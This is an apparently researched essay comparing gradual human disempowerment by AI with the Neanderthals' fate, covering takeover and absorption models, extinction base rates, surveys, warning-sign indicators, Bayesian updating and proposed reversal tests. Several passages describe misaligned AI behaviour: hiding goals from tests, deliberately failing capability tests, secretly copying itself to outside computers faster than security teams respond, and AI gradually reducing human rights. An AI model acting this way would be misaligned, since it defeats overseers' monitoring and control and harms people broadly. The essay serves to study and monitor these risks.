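Mixed institutions are a better match for the absorption model because people gain or lose control in them. In April 2024, Barnett predicted in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that AI systems with their own goals would try to join society instead of overthrowing it, by campaigning for legal rights, getting jobs and trading their labour for property. He expects people to benefit from the trade. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also commented on Carlsmith's post, thinks that for a time the most natural unit may be a larger system that includes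 both humans and AI.

Institutions such as companies can pass on their division of work between people and AI when they train successors, sell their methods or open new branches. The human share of decisions can also fall while the number of employees stays the same, much as a tribe in the dilution model changes without getting smaller.

Among Neanderthals and modern humans, the group in which the children grew up determined which population absorbed the other's genes. For humans and AI, it probably also matters, perhaps a great deal, which side joins the other's institutions. A law firm that brings in AI agents starts with human partners, human clients and professional rules that people wrote, while a company that AI agents set up, and that later hires a few people to sign documents, starts with none of these. At present, only human legislatures can grant AI systems the rights Barnett describes,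 so people have some say in the terms, whereas the Neanderthals are unlikely to have had any comparable say.

### Speed, numbers and the makers of AI

Modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for at least 170 generations, so a gradual change could have gone unnoticed within any one lifetime. AI is changing work within a single career. A programmer who trained before chatbots became popular in late 2022 can compare writing every line by hand with directing AI agents. People who remember how things were before can more easily notice a loss of control, but a fast change leaves them less time to respond. A country may need years to agree on a law, and a school system may need longer to change what it teaches.

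The comparison is weakest on population size. There were only a few thousand Neanderthals, but there are more than eight billion people, spread over every continent. The dangers of a small population were probably the main reason the Neanderthals disappeared, and they do not apply to humans, so the Neanderthals are a poor precedent for human extinction. Large numbers are much less protection against disempowerment. The Spanish conquered the Aztec empire even though it had several million subjects when Cortés landed.

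AIs could still outnumber people. By how many is hard to say, because one model can run as thousands of copies, which could count as one AI system or as thousands. The number of copies depends on chips and electricity instead of births, so it can grow much faster than any human population. It can also fall much faster, since an operator can stop copies in minutes.

The Neanderthals did not create modern humans or choose their character, and modern humans could live without them. AI systems, by contrast, run on chips and electricity that people supply, and developers train them to behave in particular ways. Cotton-Barratt compares the developers' position to caring for a large nursery of babies who, according to an oracle, will one day be extremely influential. Anyone in that position should take unusual care over the babies' upbringing.

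The value of this advantage depends on who holds it and for how long. Barnett notes that the vast majority of humanity is not developing AI, so only a small number of people choose what to build. They also compete with one another, and a company that spends longer on its models' "upbringing" may lose customers to one that doesn't. The advantage also shrinks as AI takes over more of AI development, as it has begun to do at Anthropic.

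### Traces of humans in AI and of AI in humans

In the Neanderthals' last few thousand years, the gene flow that geneticists can detect went mostly one way, into modern humans. If AI systems take the place of modern humans in the analogy, the closest parallel to this gene flow is AI that carries traces of human culture. People whom AI has changed would correspond to late Neanderthals with recent modern human ancestors, but geneticists have found no such Neanderthals.

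The late Neanderthals sampled so far seem to have stayed unmixed, which weakens them as a precedent for the absorption model, in which people change first and lose influence as a result. An equivalent today would be a farming community that refuses to use AI and keeps its own schools, crafts and customs, but can no longer afford land because AI-run companies outbid it. Such a community would be displaced, losing control without a takeover or absorption, even though it had changed very little.

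Neanderthals could also have picked up modern humans' habits without having children with them. In France, archaeologists have found tools and ornaments in a style called Châtelperronian. Some think late Neanderthals made them after contact with modern humans, while others doubt that Neanderthals made them. If the first group is right, modern humans' culture may have spread further than their DNA.

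Humans and AI already influence each other. AI systems learn from human writing, and podcasters have started to use words typical of chatbots more often. So humans are not "unmixed" in the way that the late Neanderthals were. But traces of human culture in AI are weak evidence of how people are faring. An AI system could write excellent sonnets whether people were flourishing, dependent on it for everything, or extinct.

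### Whether a surviving trace counts as survival

More Neanderthal DNA exists today than ever before. If about 6.5 billion people outside Africa have 2% each, that is equivalent to 130 million complete genomes, although many people carry copies of the same pieces. Someone who thinks that survival means leaving something behind could conclude that the Neanderthals survived. On a similar view, AI systems that carried on human languages, knowledge and values would count as humanity's heirs.

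Barnett defends a version of this. He considers the boundary around the human species arbitrary and expects most of the valuable events of the future, including friendships and discoveries, to take place among digital people. He argues that a band of hunter-gatherers might have seen farming as the end of everything that mattered, but the world turned out to hold much more than their way of life. He would regard a violent end to humanity as a terrible tragedy, and human extinction as very bad, but not as the loss of all value. He acknowledges that he stands to profit from this view as the founder of an AI company, though he held it publicly before the company existed.

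Barnett's comparison with farming leaves out some of the people who lost by the change. He describes ancestors who gave up one way of life for another and were right to do so. But in much of Europe, migrants from what is now Turkey brought farming with them, and their descendants came to far outnumber the local hunter-gatherers. Many of the hunter-gatherers never chose to take up farming, but lived with the effects of other people's choice to farm.

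Barnett gives a stronger argument in the exchange under Carlsmith's post. He imagines silicon robots that behave and feel happiness and pain exactly as people do. If they gradually acquired most of the world's wealth by lawful means, he would see no more reason to object than if a group of humans had done so.

The example assumes that the robots have feelings, but nobody knows whether real AI systems do. Barnett concedes that if they don't, a world that belonged to them could be Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children". His robots also have no abilities that people lack, whereas real AI systems can copy themselves in minutes. Laws of property and voting that are fair among humans might work very differently for a group that could double its membership overnight.

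The opposite answer is that a trace is not survival, because no Neanderthal is alive to remember, want or decide anything, however much Neanderthal DNA remains. Likewise, if the last people who spoke Nahuatl stopped using it, an AI model might still translate it perfectly, but there would be no community of speakers.

A trace may also have very little effect. In *No phenotypic consequences of archaic hominin alleles in present-day humans*, Molz, Alberro and colleagues (2024) studied protein changes that apparently set all modern humans apart from their archaic relatives. They found no detectable effects in living people who have the archaic version. That result covers only a small set of genetic differences, and other Neanderthal DNA does matter. In 2020 the geneticists Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo found that a stretch of it on chromosome 3 raises the risk of severe Covid-19. But an effect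 of that kind doesn't amount to the survival of the Neanderthals.

Cotton-Barratt describes an outcome between the two answers. AI systems gain power peacefully and then decide that people use too many resources. They use legitimate means to reduce people's rights, later cull their numbers, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. Humans would survive physically, and so would traces of their culture, but he still finds the prospect alarming. He admits that some of his distaste may be loyalty to his own species, but thinks some of it has a firmer moral basis.

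Both answers are coherent because they concern different losses. Someone who cares most about whether knowledge, art and happiness continue may accept AI systems as heirs, provided the systems can be happy. Someone who cares about people's ability to run their own lives has no reason to take comfort in a surviving trace, since the Neanderthals passed some of their genes to their descendants without passing on any of their control over events.

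### Base rates from extinct species

One case cannot show how often a more capable newcomer ends an older population, but a collection of cases might. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff gathered such collections, called reference classes, as a starting point for estimating the danger from AI that far exceeds human abilities. Forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, and then adjust it for what is special about the new case.

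One of the classes covers species that encountered a much more capable one. It includes large animals that died out soon after humans reached their territory, mammals that human activity may drive to extinction, and island birds that faced invasive mammals. The individual rates range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted average is 6.7% using an ordinary average and 0.5% using a geometric mean, which gives small values much more influence. For rates of 0.1% and 10%, for example, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. Freitas-Groff elsewhere gives the range as 0.5–6%.

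A reader suggested that other human species would be a better comparison, because AI will compete with people more directly than people competed with mammoths. Freitas-Groff found only one human species out of about 18, the Neanderthals, that modern humans might well have driven to extinction. The case for *Homo floresiensis*, a small-bodied species from the Indonesian island of Flores, seemed too uncertain to count. One in 18 is 5.6%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 27%. Freitas-Groff thought the evidence was too unclear to include human species as a separate class.

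This count includes only species that died off, not those that disappeared by interbreeding with modern humans. The table is only an illustration of how much the result depends on that choice and on which species are compared. Most of the 18 species had disappeared before modern humans could have affected them. Four were probably still alive when modern humans began to spread across Asia: the Neanderthals, *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo luzonensis* from the Philippines, and the Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals who left DNA in many people in Asia and Oceania.

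| What counts as a loss | Species compared | Losses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying off because of modern humans, with the Neanderthals as the one case | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |
| The same, but if modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Dying off or absorption, with the Neanderthals and Denisovans as cases | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| The same, among species that modern humans could have met | 4 | 2 | 50% |
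| Disappearance for any reason, among the same four | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Every row uses the same fossils. None of these rates is a forecast for AI, and the last one does not imply that modern humans were to blame, since climate or chance could have ended some of the four. But quoting "one in 18" as the risk of losing out to a more capable species assumes that absorption is not a loss. That assumption is reasonable for estimating extinction, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for estimating disempowerment.

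Across all the reference classes, Freitas-Groff puts the average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 0.03% and 4%, depending on how one combines the classes. A separate estimate, of the expected share of humanity's resources that AI comes to control, is more relevant to disempowerment and averages 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff calls such control "takeover" whether or not AI seizes the resources. People could keep their autonomy under this kind of takeover if they decided what the AI did with the resources. Freitas-Groff's rough guess is that AI will erode human autonomy over about a tenth of the future.

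All of these numbers depend on judgements about which cases to include and how to weigh them, and Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough. Critics of the method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. People who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI.

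### What researchers think is likelier

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance. They received 75 replies (56%) and published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, both of the futures in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed widely about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. The survey is also old, from before ChatGPT existed and before Kulveit and colleagues had described gradual disempowerment in detail.

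A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, from October 2023, drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%. The question combines the two outcomes, so an answer of 5% could reflect worry about a violent takeover or about a comfortable loss of influence. The survey also asked how much concern particular scenarios deserved. False information, such as fabricated videos, ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme". These answers do not rank the scenarios by probability, because a scenario can deserve concern either because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

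Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave separate estimates for extinction and for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with strong records and 3% among AI experts. Grunewald pointed out that the tournament did not ask about a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Some participants had argued that extinction was unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Those people might well survive, but living remotely would not give them any say in a world that AI controlled.

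## Warning signs under each model

People can watch for the early stages of both assimilation and extinction, even if researchers never agree on which is more likely. A warning sign is useful only if people notice it while they can still act, and if it would be less likely to appear without the danger. The signs differ between the two models, and so do the reasons people might miss them.

| | Takeover | Absorption |
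|---|---|---|
| What changes first | AI systems gain the abilities a takeover requires, such as breaking into computers, working unsupervised for weeks and recognising tests | Beginners stop learning to work without AI, and officials stop changing what it proposes |
| Later signs | Secret misconduct in tests, then failed attempts outside them | Nobody can train a replacement for the AI, and switching it off would halt an essential service |
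| Who could see it | Mainly developers, outside evaluators with access, and security teams | Employers, teachers, statistical offices and users, each of whom sees a small part |
| Time before the loss is irreversible | Perhaps months after the first change, but only hours or days after a serious attempt begins | Probably years or decades |
| Why the alarm might stay silent | A capable system has reason to hide the signs | Each step is small and often welcome, and no agreed threshold marks the danger |

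The times in the table are rough guesses based on how often AI companies release new models and how long people's careers last, and nobody has measured them.

### Concealment and gradualness

Carlsmith's analysis implies that a clean record is weak evidence about a system capable enough to hide its goals. It is better evidence about a less capable system, because hiding goals requires recognising tests, keeping plans out of written reasoning and behaving consistently across a huge number of conversations. The first systems with harmful goals would probably make mistakes that revealed them. Developers might then train those systems until the misconduct was no longer visible, without knowing whether they had removed the goals or taught the systems to hide them.

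An AI's abilities are harder to hide than its aims, because customers pay to use those abilities. An AI that finds security flaws for thousands of companies cannot easily pretend to be bad at finding them. But it could still deliberately fail a test of an ability no customer wants, such as copying itself to another computer.

Even a clear warning sign may come too late. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. They count detection as timely only while an effective response is still possible. If an AI agent needs ten minutes to copy itself to outside computers and the security team takes an hour to read its alerts, the team will find out too late to stop it. Automatic limits can help, because software can block an action before anyone understands it.

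Absorption would probably leave more time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario, with no data behind it, in which democracies keep their outward form but lose their substance over about thirty years. The length of a career gives another rough estimate. A programmer who qualified at 22 in 2022, just before chatbots became popular, will turn 65 in 2065. If everyone who qualifies later trains with AI, hardly any working programmer by then will have learned the job without it. The ability to program without AI could disappear much sooner if older programmers stop practising it.

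People may waste this time because no single step looks alarming. Suppose officials in a tax office change 30% of the decisions an AI system proposes, and this share falls by an average of two percentage points a year. If the share also varies randomly by about three points from year to year, no single year will stand out, but after ten years the officials will be changing only about 10%. A manager could spot the trend by comparing each year with the first, but still would not know whether the officials had stopped checking or the AI had stopped making mistakes.

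The usual measures of success can completely fail to show the change, as a head count does in the dilution model of Amadei and colleagues. A hospital could employ as many doctors as before, pay them better and cure more patients, while the doctors made fewer and fewer of the treatment decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people also have little to compare the present with, because no society has ever had institutions that could run without human work.

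### How linguists track a language in decline

Linguists have long dealt with losses of this kind. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), written by an expert group, lists nine factors to consider, and the number of speakers is only one. Others include the settings in which people use the language, government policy, the community's attitude toward the language, and the quality of written and recorded material.

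Specialists most often judge how endangered a language is by whether parents pass it on to their children. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* describes this as the general scholarly consensus. UNESCO's experts grade this transmission from 5 to 0. At 5, all generations speak the language. At 4, most children speak it, though perhaps only at home. At 3, children no longer learn it at home as their mother tongue. At 2, mostly grandparents and older people speak it. At 1, only a few people of the great-grandparents' generation speak it, and at 0 nobody does.

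This grade can fall long before the number of speakers does. If the youngest speakers are 30 and live to 80, a language at grade 3 will have speakers for another fifty years. The community has much less time to save it by raising children in it, because the remaining speakers will soon be too old to do so.

A language can also lose importance without losing any of its old uses. UNESCO describes communities that keep speaking their language wherever they did before but use the dominant language in schools, in new workplaces and on the internet. People could lose importance in the same way if they kept all their present tasks while AI took on every new one. Some of the research that Claude leads at Anthropic may be new work of this kind rather than work that people used to do.

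UNESCO's experts warn against relying on a single factor or adding up the grades. In one of their examples, mostly grandparents speak the language (grade 2), and mainly at ceremonies and festivals (grade 2), but most of the community wants to keep it (grade 4). The average of 2.7 would hide both how urgent the problem is and the best reason for hope. Even a language with a grade of 5 is not guaranteed to survive, since parents can stop passing it on at any time.

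Such warnings are easy to ignore. According to The Language Closet's *how do we assess language vitality* (2024), UNESCO's own atlas of endangered languages rated languages by transmission alone. The grades are guidelines for expert judgement and do not predict, with a known margin of error, when a language will disappear.

### A similar scale for skills and offices

A similar scale for human control could grade the skills people need to work without AI. It could also grade offices, meaning posts whose holders have the authority to make decisions. Teachers and senior colleagues would take the place of parents. The following is one possible version, which nobody has yet tested.

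| Grade | Skill | Office |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Beginners learn to work without AI and practise regularly | The holder examines cases and corrects the AI when it is wrong |
| 4 | Most beginners learn to do so, but only for some tasks | The holder examines difficult cases and approves the rest |
| 3 | Beginners no longer learn it, but experienced staff can still do it | The holder could judge a case but rarely has time |
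| 2 | Only staff close to retirement can do it | The holder approves everything, and only a few senior colleagues could judge a case |
| 1 | A few retired people remember how | Nobody in the organisation could judge a case |
| 0 | Nobody can do it | The post has disappeared or exists only on paper |

The most useful way to measure skill loss would be to test beginners without AI. Suppose a profession has forty age groups of equal size, and beginners suddenly stop learning a skill that everyone else has. The share of the whole profession with the skill would fall by only 2.5 percentage points a year and would still be 90% after four years, but among new entrants it would be zero from the first year. Many professions already examine beginners and could keep part of the exam free of AI.

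Offices are harder to assess because a signature looks the same whether or not the official has read the file. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests sending overseers cases they ought to reject and counting how many they miss. A benefits officer who approved 18 out of 20 such cases would have little control. A commenter on the post replies that this method mostly catches errors that testers expect. It can also miss institutional failures, such as when officials notice a mistake but do nothing because they fear blame. Testers could partly address this by checking whether each rejection changed the final decision.

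*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes measuring control in groups by looking for decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can settle a decision by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power by losing any one member. The report suggests tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

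In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. If AI systems replace two of the people, every minimal decisive coalition still includes at least one person. If an AI system replaces a third, the three AI systems can decide everything alone, and the two remaining people can decide nothing without them. The third replacement therefore matters far more than the first two, although each reduces the number of people by one. A committee thus has an identifiable threshold that a head count would miss.

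Real committees can lose control without reaching this threshold. For example, five members who all follow the same AI adviser still have five votes. Moon and Boudreaux also warn that AI can control the agenda by shaping which options reach people, as software can when it sorts job applications.

### What organisations monitor now

Most current monitoring of advanced AI is designed to detect signs of takeover or prevent misuse. Leading AI companies have safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. AI would reach the highest threshold for self-improvement if, for example, it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of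 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers models that might interfere with people's efforts to direct, change or shut them down. Neither version sets a threshold for how much a hospital or government may depend on AI.

Outside evaluators gained better access in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

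These evaluators are better placed than other outsiders to see early signs of a takeover, much as Gray Swan's public tests reveal cheating that companies might not report. They are less likely to see assimilation, because most of it would happen among the companies' customers. But they could record how often an AI company's staff overrule its models, and whether new engineers can work without the models.

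Moon and Boudreaux state that there are no widely accepted metrics for absorption. They note that existing AI evaluations test systems' capabilities, safety and alignment, but not their effects on human decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues suggest many possible measures. For the economy, these include AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. Researchers could also track how much widely consumed cultural material AI produces, and how complex laws are, as a sign of whether people can understand them.

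Some of these measures would be much easier to collect than others. Streaming services can count AI-generated songs, but few companies would willingly disclose which of their major decisions AI had made. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not say what level of any measure should cause alarm.

One attempt to collect such evidence is *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website that brings together indicators for the economy, culture and society. Another, *Who's in Charge?*, measures a narrower kind of disempowerment, in the beliefs, values and actions of individual users. This is useful evidence for the absorption model, but it doesn't cover what happens inside institutions. The forum post *I started with a workplace question* calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep, because people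 might remain formally accountable for decisions they can no longer control.

Many of the available figures measure only how much people use AI, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that heavy use is not necessarily disempowering. One commenter cites musical instruments, which let people make music that would be nearly impossible with their voices alone. The post suggests combining figures on AI use with interviews and other research on users.

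### A sign that fits both models

AI's growing share of AI research fits both models. A system that wanted power would gain from directing work on its successors, and a company gradually becoming dependent on AI would hand that work over to it. The share could also grow simply because AI is useful, with people still in control.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. For a model M and a sign S,

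P(M | S) = P(S | M) × P(M) / P(S)

Here P(M) is the probability of the model before anyone sees the sign, and P(S | M) is how likely the sign would be if the model were right. P(S) is how likely the sign is overall, and P(M | S) is the updated probability of the model. Dividing the formula for takeover by the formula for absorption gives

P(takeover | S) / P(absorption | S) = [P(S | takeover) / P(S | absorption)] × [P(takeover) / P(absorption)]

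If the sign is equally likely under both models, the fraction in the first square brackets is 1, so the odds between the models stay the same.

In an example with invented numbers, people first lose control through a takeover in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, first lose it through absorption in 200, and keep it in 700. AI comes to lead most of a large company's research in 90% of the futures in which people lose control, by either route, and in 45% of the others. If people see this happen, 90 takeover futures, 180 absorption futures and 315 others remain possible. Both dangers have become more likely, but absorption is still twice as likely as takeover.

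Investigators then look for evidence that an AI model has secretly copied itself to computers outside the company. Suppose they would find it in 35% of the remaining futures that end in takeover and 5% of those that don't.

| What people know | Takeover | Absorption | People keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| AI leads most of the research | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| It does, and investigators find a secret copy | 56% | 16% | 28% |
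| It does, and investigators find no copy | 11% | 32% | 57% |

Finding a copy multiplies the odds of takeover relative to absorption by seven. Finding none only lowers the probability of takeover from 15% to 11%, because in this example most systems planning a takeover escape detection. If investigators could find evidence in 90% of the futures that lead to takeover, finding none would lower the probability to about 2%. Better access for evaluators would therefore make both positive and negative results more informative.

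A sharp fall in beginners' unaided skill would be some evidence for assimilation, because a takeover does not require it. But people who cannot work without AI are also easier for an AI system to overpower, which weakens that evidence.

### Low influence and permanent loss

In their October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much effective influence people have now from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently once a particular hazardous process is under way. People can have little influence for a time and later regain it, or have plenty and be about to lose it for good.

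A country under emergency rule may have little democracy now but a very good chance of recovering it if its courts still work and the government has to hold an election. People in a country where ministers overrule their AI advisers every day may have a lot of influence now, but they have a poor chance of keeping it if the country has closed its training colleges for officials and scrapped every system that works without AI.

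Sienicki and Sienicki give no scale or estimate for either quantity, but they set a high standard of proof for claims of permanent loss. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why there is no realistic way to recover, and failure to recover by a certain date is not enough.

Hebrew shows why this standard makes sense. It had no native speakers for well over a thousand years, so a linguist in 1800 might reasonably have considered it gone for good as a spoken language. Enthusiasts were able to bring it back into daily use around 1900 because it had a large literature and Jews still used it for prayer and scholarship. UNESCO warns that without adequate documentation, nobody can revive an extinct language.

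The equivalent of documentation for skills would be manuals, recordings and working equipment. AI tutors might also help people relearn a skill, but not if they wanted it back because they no longer trusted AI.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that dependence on AI has a threshold beyond which recovery is almost impossible. Their model follows human skill, *H*, and the share of tasks people delegate, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

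dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which depends on the tasks people still do themselves. The second represents forgetting, which grows as people delegate more tasks to AI. The constants α and β set how fast people learn and forget. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too.

In simulations, people kept most of their skill in the long run as long as AI's ability was below 80% of an expert's. Average human skill ended up at 0.59 when AI had 85% of an expert's ability, 0.16 at 90%, and 0.05 at 95%. A modest improvement in AI could therefore move a profession from moderate dependence to near-total loss of skill.

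The evidence for this threshold is weak. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate separately for each of four fields, using one measured decline per field, so the model was bound to match those declines. One of them was the fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries over nearly two decades, using internet use as a proxy for delegation, but many other things changed in schools in that time. By their measure, which compares AI's test scores with human experts', GPT-4 crossed the threshold in March 2023. Studies since then have found some loss of unaided skill but nothing like a collapse. The simulated figures describe where skill finally settles, so a very slow collapse is still possible.

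Their claim that the loss would be almost irreversible also needs qualifying. In the equation, relearning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns. If people stopped delegating altogether, skill would rise from 0 to 0.9 in only about three times as long as it takes to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss lasts in the model because people never stop delegating while AI is better than they are. Whether a loss is permanent may therefore depend less on whether people can relearn a skill than on whether they will accept worse results while they do.

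### The reversal test

In November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for certain uses of AI, including those that are difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Regulators would need a way to tell which uses are difficult to reverse. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly ask whether people can, in practice, reverse the delegation of decisions to AI.

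A reversal test would measure this directly. An organisation removes the AI from one function in a simulation or another safe setting. It records how much of the work people can do, how many mistakes they make, how long they would need to restore the full service, and what that would cost. It then compares the recovery time with how long the public can manage without the service.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to handle 10,000 claims a week and has kept 20 officers who can each decide 75 claims a week without it. Handling every claim without AI would take about 133 officers, so the office would have to train 113 more. With six-month courses for 30 people at a time, this would take two years. The extra officers would cost about 4.5 million a year, at 40,000 each. The office fails the test because claimants who need money for food cannot wait two years, even though people could eventually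 take the function back.

The test also suggests a remedy. If 3,000 of the weekly claims are urgent, 40 officers could handle them while others trained. Keeping 20 more officers in practice would cost 800,000 a year and would make it possible to switch the AI off without leaving the most vulnerable people unpaid.

The test has to cover judgement as well as routine tasks. Park and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who had long relied on automation. The pilots could still fly well by hand and would have passed a test of that alone, but 38% failed basic simulator tasks that required them to keep track of their situation.

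Reversal tests are useful under both models because they measure dependence, which is central to assimilation and makes a takeover easier. They are also harder for an AI system to fake than tests of its own behaviour. A system waiting for an opportunity to take over can behave perfectly in every test, but it cannot give staff skills they do not have. This advantage disappears if the same AI designs the test or marks the results. Backup systems also need to be independent, because a second AI system built on the same model may fail at the same time for the same reason.

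One office managing without AI would not prove that a whole country could. If a fault forced thousands of offices to switch off the same AI model at once, they would compete for the same retired experts. Governments would need to test several connected services together, as they already do in some emergency exercises.

Regular tests might also slow the loss of skill. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. The figure depends on a doubtful model, but practice clearly helps people keep a skill. Practice also takes time, so a firm that did it voluntarily could lose business to one that did not. A rule that applied to all competitors would avoid this problem.

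### Harmless specialisation

One objection is that such measures would condemn ordinary specialisation. Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food, repair a phone or set a broken bone, but few would say they have lost control of their lives as a result. Slide-rule calculation would get a very low grade on the skill scale, and hardly anyone would mind.

The reversal test avoids much of this problem because it applies to functions rather than individuals. A city of a million people needs only enough water engineers to keep the water running if the automatic controls fail. In ordinary specialisation, people who lack a skill depend on people who have it, and who need customers, live under the same laws and have to train successors. If only AI systems have the skill, these ties may be missing.

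Under UNESCO's language scale, too, multilingualism alone does not necessarily threaten a language, since people can speak one language at work and another at home for generations. The danger grows when the dominant language enters the home and children stop learning the other one. Similarly, people could delegate most of their work to AI and stay in control, as long as they kept the functions that let them change everything else, such as elections, courts, command of the armed forces, and the ability to correct or replace AI systems.

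Modern farming would fail a reversal test, because no rich country could quickly go back to ploughing with horses without severe food shortages. But farmers who use tractors still decide what to plant. Failing the test is therefore a sign of dependence, and it becomes a sign of lost control only if the system people depend on also makes the decisions. A regulator would need to assess both who actually makes the decisions and whether people still have the skills to judge them. A farm would do badly on both if the farmer approved whatever planting plan an AI system proposed and could not tell whether it was sensible.

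Somebody still has to decide which functions matter enough to test, and no formula can settle that. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that usefully extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Testing everything would be enormously expensive and would lead organisations to look for ways around the rules, but regulators who tested too little might discover that a function was essential only after nobody could perform it. Many governments already keep lists of critical services, such as electricity, water and telecommunications, and could begin with those.
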